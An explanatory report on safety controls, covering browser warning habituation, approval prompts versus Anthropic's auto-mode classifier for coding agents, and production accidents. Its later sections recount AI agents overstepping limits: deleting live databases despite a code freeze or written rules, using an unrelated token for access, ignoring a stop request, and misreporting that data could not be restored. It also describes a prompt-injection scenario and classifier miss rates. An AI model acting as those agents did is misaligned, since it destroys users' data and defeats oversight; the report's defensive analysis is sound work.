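Two earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox certificate warning found click-through rates of 55 to 80 percent, compared with 33 percent in the field. In one of them, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory tests of product warnings probably overstate compliance, but these experiments understated it because participants had to get past the warning to do what the researchers had asked.

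As with drug alerts, dismissing a browser warning is not always a mistake. Many people who dismissed a certificate warning were visiting a harmless site whose operator had been careless, but people who dismissed a malware warning were nearly always wrong. If Chrome's dismissal rate of 23.2 percent held for all 6 million malware warnings in its sample, users went on to a dangerous page about 1.4 million times in roughly a month.

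### A redesign that worked without being understood

Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users did, partly because Firefox stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome.

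The design of the warning also affected how users responded. When Google briefly showed a copy of Firefox's warning in Chrome, the share of warnings that users heeded rose to 44 percent. Felt and colleagues then tried to write a warning that people would understand, or at least obey. They replaced terms such as "security certificate" with a plain sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information.

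The researchers tested comprehension with 7,537 responses to short online surveys. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. The share of people who chose the correct answer, the hacker, rose from 37.7 percent with the old text to 49.2 percent with the new. Random guessing would have produced 50 percent. The new text did not help people work out which of their data was at risk.

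Felt and colleagues tested behaviour separately by showing users of pre-release Chrome four versions of the warning. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

| Text | Layout | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

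The new text alone made almost no difference to behaviour, but the new layout nearly doubled the share of warnings that users heeded. When Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, the share rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later. These results fit Leveson's advice after the Therac-25 accidents to make safe actions easy and dangerous ones hard. They fit less well with the step model of warnings, in which people act on a message because they have understood it.

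The gain in safety is smaller than these percentages suggest. Users still dismissed nearly four warnings in ten, and Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings were about real attacks. If most were false alarms, the new layout mainly turned people away from harmless sites. The researchers also worried that some users would overlook the "Advanced" link and switch to another browser, though they saw no complaints from people who could not find it.

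### Measuring habituation

Click-through rates show what people do about a warning but not whether they looked at it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure this more directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

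Vance, Jenkins and colleagues found in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that people's attention to repeated warnings recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over five days. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. The average number of times their eyes came to rest on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth.

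People don't see 160 warnings a day in normal life, and rating pictures inside a scanner has no consequences, so the same researchers ran a three-week field experiment. In it, 102 students installed and reviewed three phone apps each weekday. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The students were to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They had passed a quiz on the four, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

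Students who always saw the same style of message rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at the start and 55 percent after three weeks. For students whose messages kept changing, the share fell from 87 to 76 percent, so changing the design prevented about two thirds of the decline. The first group's rate fell even though they had been told to reject these apps, knew what to look for and had a reason to care. None of the apps was dangerous, so the students had no bad experiences to restore their attention. Three weeks is too short to know whether people eventually get used to the changing messages as well.

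These students saw an average of 4.7 permission messages each weekday, while most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one certificate warning a month. This difference may be why the redesigned Chrome warning stayed effective for months. It also suggests that showing fewer warnings can keep people paying attention at least as well as redesigning them.

### Errors that users cannot override

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a website replace the warning with a block. Once a browser has connected securely to the site, the site can instruct it to use only secure connections for a set period, often a year. During that time, the browser changes any unencrypted link to the site into an encrypted one. If the certificate check fails, the browser shows an error page with no option to continue. A browser that has never visited the site has not received the instruction, so browser makers also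 include a built-in list of HSTS sites.

Certificate warnings that users could not override were already common in Chrome in 2013. Chrome's built-in protections covered sites such as Google, PayPal and Twitter, and users could not dismiss 20 percent of its certificate warnings. Firefox had no such list of HSTS sites at the time, and its figure was 1 percent. Akhawe and Felt left these blocks out of their click-through rates and estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers. Chrome users who turned back from a warning on PayPal, for example, were not counted as heeding it, because they had no option to continue.

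Akhawe and Felt describe the general rule for which errors users may override. The browser blocks the page if it is certain that an attack is under way, and lets the user decide if the alarm might be false. HSTS is an exception, because the browser blocks the page even though it still cannot tell an attack from an expired certificate. It can do so because the site has committed to keeping its certificate valid and has accepted that visitors will be locked out if it fails.

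The condition that justifies a hard stop in prescribing also explains why browser makers let each site decide whether to remove the override. If one certificate error in 1,000 is an attack, blocking every error does more good than harm only if an attack is more than 999 times as harmful as keeping someone away from a harmless site. That may be true of a bank account but is hardly true of a sports club's fixture list. A bank that renews its certificates on time also produces fewer false alarms, which makes the block easier to justify. HSTS lets the bank block users from bypassing certificate errors on its own site without imposing the same block on the club's.

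When the block is wrong, the user cannot reach the site and can do little except wait. The site loses visitors, which gives its operator a strong reason to fix the certificate. A warning that users can override puts less pressure on the operator, because some visitors accept the risk and continue. Placing the burden of a block on both the user and the site is reasonable when the operator made the mistake, but less fair when a wifi login page causes the error, since neither is at fault.

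Letting users dismiss malware and phishing warnings is harder to defend. In 2013 Chrome and Firefox both allowed it because Google's list of dangerous sites was occasionally wrong, even though Akhawe and Felt considered the false alarms too rare to matter. The override mostly helped people reach sites that would harm them. It did little for sites listed by mistake, because Firefox's warnings still turned away more than nine in ten visitors.

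### Encrypting the rest of the web

Felt ended a presentation on the redesign with a to-do list whose first item was "Warn only when under attack". In 2013, the most common certificate error occurred on sites whose certificates did not come from a trusted organisation. Operators of public sites now have little reason to use such certificates because, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), a certificate that Chrome trusts is free and easy to get.

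Cheaper certificates also helped with the larger problem of sites that used no encryption. These sites had no certificate to check, so they never triggered a certificate warning. For years, browsers therefore interrupted people who visited a badly configured secure site but not people whose connection had no protection. In 2015, about 30 to 45 percent of pages opened in Chrome used encryption. By around 2020 the share had reached 95 to 99 percent, where it has roughly stayed. Replacing an unencrypted connection with an encrypted one is a form of substitution, and it protects even people who have never noticed a security warning.

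The remaining few percent still matter, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted connection to send someone to a malicious page. Chrome's main safeguard used to be a "Not Secure" label in the address bar. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can overlook the label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. The label may not appear at all if an unencrypted page redirects to an encrypted one before the browser can show it.

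On 21 October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks every user for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, unless they turn the setting off. Chrome first tries to connect securely and asks only if that fails. Google had offered the setting as an option since 2022, and earlier in 2026 it turned the setting on for the more than one billion people using Chrome's enhanced protection mode.

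In 2015, Google could not have required permission to open unencrypted pages without interrupting people constantly. Even now, Thompson and colleagues estimate that a warning on every unencrypted page would interrupt about one page visit in 50. Someone who opens 100 pages a day would see 14 warnings a week. Chrome avoids most of these by not asking again about sites the user visits regularly. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that permission lapses only after at least two weeks without a visit. Google also asked the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic to switch to encrypted connections. When a company switches, the warning disappears for all its visitors.

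Chrome also exempts addresses on private networks, such as the settings page of a home router. Nobody can get an ordinary trusted certificate for 192.168.0.1, because thousands of routers share that address. An attacker would also have to be on the same local network to exploit the connection. According to ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026), a company's internal site with an ordinary domain name may still trigger the warning, which leaves IT staff to add encryption to old systems or explain the message to employees.

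In early data from the rollout, nearly 95 percent of desktop users saw no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1 percent saw three or more. These figures do not measure how people respond to the warning. The new message is still a confirmation prompt with a "Continue to site" button, and most people who press the button will probably come to no harm. The few who see the message several times a week may learn to press the button without reading, as the students did with their apps.

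## Approval prompts for AI agents

Most Chrome users rarely see the new warning about unencrypted sites, but a developer whose AI agent asks before every command may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. People approve almost all of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began replacing most of them with an automated check.

### From proposed command to prompt

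Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. The language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result to the model. In manual mode, the program asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It reads and searches files without asking because these actions change nothing.

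Suppose the model proposes the command "python3 setup.py". The user sees the command and can approve it once, tell the program not to ask again, or refuse. Users can also write rules for which commands to always allow, ask about or deny. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" prevents many interruptions, but it also permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

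A single approval can cover more than the user can see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, gives the example of a setup command that looks routine but runs whatever code the setup script contains. Prompts that showed a command without its effects contributed to 31 of the reports. Automatic approval contributed to 80, because some users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

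### The pause and the decision

An approval prompt combines two controls of different rank. The pause is an engineering control if the surrounding program enforces it, because the command cannot run until the user answers, whether or not the user is watching the screen. The decision is an administrative control because it depends on the user's attention. The Therac-25 also paused after the first overdose in Tyler, but the pause protected the patient only until the operator pressed a key.

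Some agents have no enforced pause before many of their actions, and the model chooses when to ask for approval. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser for its user, to request confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model asked in 91.0 percent of the cases where it should have. The rate was higher for critical actions, at 100 percent for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9 percent for high-stakes messages.

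OpenAI considers 91.0 percent an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. If the figure were accurate and failures were independent, the model would ask before every action in a task with ten such actions only about 39 percent of the time (0.91 to the power of 10). An enforced pause avoids this problem, although its designers can still leave an action off the list. These tests also measure only whether the model asked, not whether the user gave the right answer.

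OpenAI's "Watch Mode" automatically pauses ChatGPT agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation while the agent is working in a sensitive place, such as an email or bank account. This ensures that the user is present, but not that they are paying attention. Elsewhere, the agent can sometimes carry on if the user does not respond to a request for feedback, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

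A written instruction to ask first is weaker still. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no other software blocked the deletions.

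Questions from the model are still useful because they can address ambiguities that a fixed list of commands would miss. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The most common reason, at 35 percent, is to offer the user a choice between approaches, which a program that only pauses before deletions would not do.

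### How people use the prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and later, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that they approved 97 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before starting, so they do not approve everything an agent shows them. But a plan is easier to have an opinion about than a shell command, and a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work differently.

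The approval rate leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. About half or more of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Automatic approval also grows with experience. An Anthropic study from February 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users fully auto-approved about 20 percent of their sessions and that experienced users did so more often. This may reflect growing trust in the agent. But manual approval was the default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the study's text in The Greek Courier, notes that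 some users may have taken a while to change the settings to suit them.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers probably understate carelessness, since few people like to describe themselves as careless. However, 76.6 percent said they looked harder at riskier requests, such as those to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

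### Why 97 percent says little about mistakes

Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click without reading. That is plausible, but careful users would produce the same figure if the agent rarely proposed anything harmful. Let b be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous prompts that users refuse, and f the share of harmless prompts that they refuse. Then

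refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3 percent of the harmless ones for other reasons. They would approve 97.0 percent of all prompts if they missed every dangerous one, and 96.9 percent if they caught them all. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how well users catch dangerous requests, and researchers have to plant some to measure it.

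Anthropic tested permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, which resembles the habituation seen with browser warnings. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to make an automated check the default, so independent replication would be valuable.

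In Yan's independent, preregistered experiment, participants judged actions much better than Anthropic's testers had, but still far from reliably. The participants, who did not work in software, went through a simulated day with an assistant that handled email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or deny all 18 of the assistant's actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They approved those seven 40.3 percent of the time, and the actions the task required 94.1 percent of the time. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers partly because Yan described each action in plain language and the day had only 18 prompts. The two studies also set different problems, since buying unrequested travel insurance is less obviously wrong than running a destructive command.

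Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants (88.2 percent) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. Only 20.6 percent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A second group, who wrote their own rules before the day began, provided evidence that people also approve actions they do not want. In 56 cases, these participants were asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of them.

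Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else, though it looks like the cautious middle option. Yan cannot explain why this group approved more than the first, and the comparison covers only the actions that their rules required them to review. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

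### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for most prompts, became the default for new sessions on several of Claude Code's paid plans from 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Actions that only read files go ahead as before, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those cannot influence its decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks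 in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | Data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
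| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic wrote that this would be a big improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

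The later study suggests that few people do. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, who blocked 13.6 percent. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to just 943 of the 1,053 commands.

Anthropic's other evidence is harder to interpret. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude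 models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09 percent, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. Willison (2026), an outside developer who has warned about such attacks, wanted more independent confirmation.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test of auto mode. Yan cites it as showing that automated permission systems miss some actions when the user's request is deliberately ambiguous.

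### Where the classifier ranks

A classifier that blocks an action is an engineering control because it works without the user's attention, but it is weaker than most interlocks. A microwave's door switch detects whether the door is open, while the classifier has to estimate what a command will do and whether the user would agree to it. Even for actions that Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, the block depends on the classifier identifying them correctly. The user can also get around these blocks by leaving auto mode or running the command personally, so they are not strictly hard stops.

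The protection a classifier gives also depends on what happens after it detects a problem. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions first. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46.1 percent of the time. Claude Code's classifier mostly avoids this weakness because it blocks the action and sends the agent to look for another way, without first asking a tired user to decide.

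### What only the user knows

The best argument for keeping prompts is that harm often depends on what the user wants. In Yan's simulated day, 12 of 34 people approved an action that would permanently delete an old work timesheet. The command is the same whether the timesheet is clutter or the only record of unpaid overtime. The user can tell at once which it is, while software can only infer it from what the user has told it.

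In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might do it by overwriting the project's shared history, which the request did not cover. Salerno and colleagues found that developers do consider whether a request fits the task, with 67.3 percent saying they were less likely to grant one that did not.

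To judge an action, users have to know what it will do as well as what they want. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed and that exactly matched the user's request. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code. The other updated a database and deleted three of its tables. A user who saw only the commands would probably have approved them too, having just requested them. The paper's solution is to run commands in a sandbox first and give the approver, in this case a model, a short report of the effects. The report on the database showed that it shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify a block.

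In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information also helps people. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, so the user cannot tell from the request that it breaks the rule. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

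| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The best version more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the short description, though volunteers also refused slightly more safe requests. Most of the gain came from adding information. The last version's advantage over the full log may have been due to chance, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers far more reason to be suspicious than a developer normally has. The prompt also needs software that can work out the consequence.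 In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2 percent of violations. For the rest, the prompt would not have shown the user an alarming consequence.

Careful decisions also take time. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent, and people needed more than three times that long to read the most informative prompt. A designer who adds detail to each prompt therefore has to show fewer prompts, or users will stop reading the details.

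The argument from user intent thus justifies prompts when users see few of them, can read the consequences and have time to judge before anything irreversible happens. Existing products often don't meet these conditions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Yan suggests two ways to reduce the number of prompts while leaving the decision with the user. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule that covers only that person. For a reversible action, it could show a short countdown so the user can cancel, and offer an undo option afterwards. Neither would suit an irreversible action, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

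## Production accidents and the controls added afterwards

A company's production systems are the live computers and databases that its customers use. A command that is harmless on a test copy can shut down a business when someone runs it in production. In the accidents below, a person or an AI agent with the technical permission to do so gave a valid command, and the computers carried it out.

The companies involved then added controls. One way to judge each control is to ask whether it would have stopped the original accident if everyone had behaved as before. A reminder to be careful fails this test because it works only by changing behaviour. A control should at least pass this test, since its designers already know which accident they need to prevent.

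### A mistyped input at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. On 28 February 2017, a typing mistake took its storage service, S3, offline in the Northern Virginia region for about four hours. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) lists the workplace tools Slack and Trello among the affected products.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports that a team was investigating why S3's billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 am Pacific time, an authorised team member following an established playbook ran a command meant to remove a small number of servers. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed a larger set.

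The lost servers supported two other parts of S3. The index records where every file in the region is, and S3 cannot read, list, store or delete files without it. The placement system finds space for new files, which it can do only when the index is working. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a complete restart.

AWS had designed S3 to keep working when servers fail, but it had not completely restarted the index or the placement system in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. The index had fully recovered by 1:18 pm and the placement system by 1:54 pm. Meanwhile, other AWS services that relied on S3 also failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page because the tool for this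 depended on S3.

Authorisation and a playbook are administrative controls, and both were in place. Neither could detect a wrong input.

### Limits on the rate and size of a command

AWS engineers remove servers routinely, so the company could not eliminate the command. It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of S3 below its minimum required capacity.

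These two limits work in different ways. Let n be the number of servers the operator asks to remove, r the number the tool removes per minute, and t the minutes until someone stops it. Let C be the current number of servers and M the minimum. Then

servers lost = the smallest of n, r × t and C − M

Suppose a system has 1,000 servers and needs 800. An operator who means to remove 50 types 500, and without limits the system fails. If the tool removes only five servers a minute and someone notices the mistake after ten minutes, 50 are gone. If nobody notices for an hour, the rate limit alone would allow the tool to remove 300, but a required minimum of 800 servers stops it after 200.

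If set correctly, the minimum would have prevented the 2017 outage even if the operator had made the same mistake and nobody had noticed. The slower rate might not have been enough by itself, because it only gives people more time to react. AWS does not say how quickly the servers were removed or when the team noticed.

A confirmation prompt would have been a weaker remedy, because someone who has just mistyped a number usually believes it is right and would probably confirm it. A prompt with a warning that the command would disable the index would help more, but software that can detect this can also block the command. Blocking makes sense here because engineers almost never need to take a storage system below the capacity it requires. They may occasionally need to, for example to disconnect servers quickly during an attack, and AWS does not say whether they can override the limit.

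Even with a minimum server count, an operator could still remove the wrong servers, as long as enough remained. AWS therefore began checking its other tools for similar gaps and brought forward work to divide the index into smaller sections, which can recover faster. None of the changes it announced relied on telling operators to type more carefully.

### The code freeze at Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language requests, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

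The agent deleted the live database anyway. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. By its account, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. The commands reached live data because the app used one database for both development and customers, which Lemkin had not realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin called the false answer a lie. SaaStr also gives a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups.

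The agent's account of its own motives deserves similar caution. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model will produce an explanation when someone asks for one, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback. Most public information about the accident comes from Lemkin's posts and short statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

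### Why an instruction is an administrative control

An instruction to a model is an administrative control aimed at the agent. Lemkin's freeze was only text, as was the request to confirm before acting that failed to protect a researcher's inbox. Unless other software checks each command against the instruction, a command that breaks the rule still runs. The freeze therefore protected the database only while the model followed it, just as a sign on a power press protects only an operator who obeys it.

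According to SaaStr, Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register quotes the same number next to a complaint about 4,000 invented database records, so it is unclear which instruction he meant. Repeating an instruction may make a model more likely to comply, but it does not block the forbidden action.

Even an agent that almost always follows instructions can be dangerous if it runs enough commands. If it follows an instruction 99.9 percent of the time and failures are independent, it has only about a 37 percent chance of running 1,000 commands without violating it. In practice, failures may cluster, because whatever caused one can cause another. On 20 July, Lemkin tried another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

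Instructions can also fail when an agent follows them. In another accident, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to work on a website. His own account, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how the agent ran a command in Terraform, a program for managing cloud systems, that wiped the platform behind his online courses. Fortune (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop that gave the software wrong information about which systems were real, so a clean-up of duplicates erased the originals. Telling the agent to delete only duplicates would not have corrected that information.

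Instructions are still worth giving because they tell an agent what the user wants, and an agent that usually follows them will cause fewer accidents. But a user who must prevent all changes during a code freeze needs software that rejects them, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

### Separating development from production

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as initially a beta release.

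According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but not the production one. For most apps, it can read live data through a read-only copy. If Lemkin's app had worked this way, the same commands would have destroyed test data and left the customer records intact, even though the agent ignored the freeze. Separating the databases is an engineering control because the destructive command still exists but cannot reach the live data.

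This protection has gaps. It covers only the production database, so the agent can still delete records that a user collects before publishing the app. The rule about production covers the database that Replit manages, but some users connect their own. Under an older system, copying an app could leave both apps and their published versions sharing one database, and Replit shut down the last of these only in June 2026.

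Publishing an update can also delete production data, because any table or column the agent deleted in development is then deleted in production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, so the safeguard is again a confirmation prompt. A user who renames a table must also confirm that it is a rename, or the data is lost. Replit cannot simply block changes that remove data, because developers often have good reasons to remove a column.

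The company's other remedies would have helped less. A planning-only mode lets users talk to the agent without risking changes to the app, but it protects only those who turn it on. Better rollback reduces the damage after a deletion. Giving the agent documentation about backups makes false advice less likely, but would not have saved the database.

### The dispute over Kiro

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that an AWS service failed for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. They said the agent had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

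Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role, a set of permissions broader than it should have been. It says the problem affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

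Amazon argues that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. The permissions would have allowed it, and the S3 outage shows how much damage a person can do. But the agent may still have made a difference, since an engineer might have looked for a repair that did not involve deleting anything. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not give error rates with or without them.

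Accounts of a second incident also conflict. In a public statement, Amazon called the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false", but the Financial Times quotes the company as blaming user error "in both instances" and saying that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The disagreement may therefore be about what counts as an AWS outage.

Amazon's main announced remedy was mandatory peer review for production access, which The Decoder says was missing before the incidents. As with an approval prompt, software may enforce the wait for a reviewer, but the reviewer's decision is an administrative control. It is unclear whether review would have prevented this accident. If the reviewer approves an engineer's access but not each command, the reviewer might never see the plan to delete the environment.

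Too little information is public to settle this. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report. Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards", but the only others it has named involve staff training. Narrowing the misconfigured role's permissions could have stopped the deletion without relying on anyone's judgement. Amazon has presumably done this, though it does not say so in its statement.

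### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, is much better documented. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, have published detailed accounts.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's side. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, on Railway. It found a token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion command. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production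 database.

The agent was working under written rules, and Crane published the agent's later admission that it had broken them. One rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A Railway volume is not part of git, so the rule's wording did not cover this deletion, although its purpose obviously did. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but the agent produced it afterwards, as Replit's agent did with its own.

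PocketOS kept backups on the same volume as its data, so the deletion removed both. AWS's status page had a similar dependency and stopped updating when S3 failed. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, but on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway also kept separate copies for disasters, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both sides confirmed Railway later recovered it.

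Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The same deletion through the company's API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Agents tend to use the API, so the 48-hour window usually did not cover their deletions.

Railway and its customer disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane, who created it to manage web addresses, says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than the job required.

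### A delay compared with a confirmation

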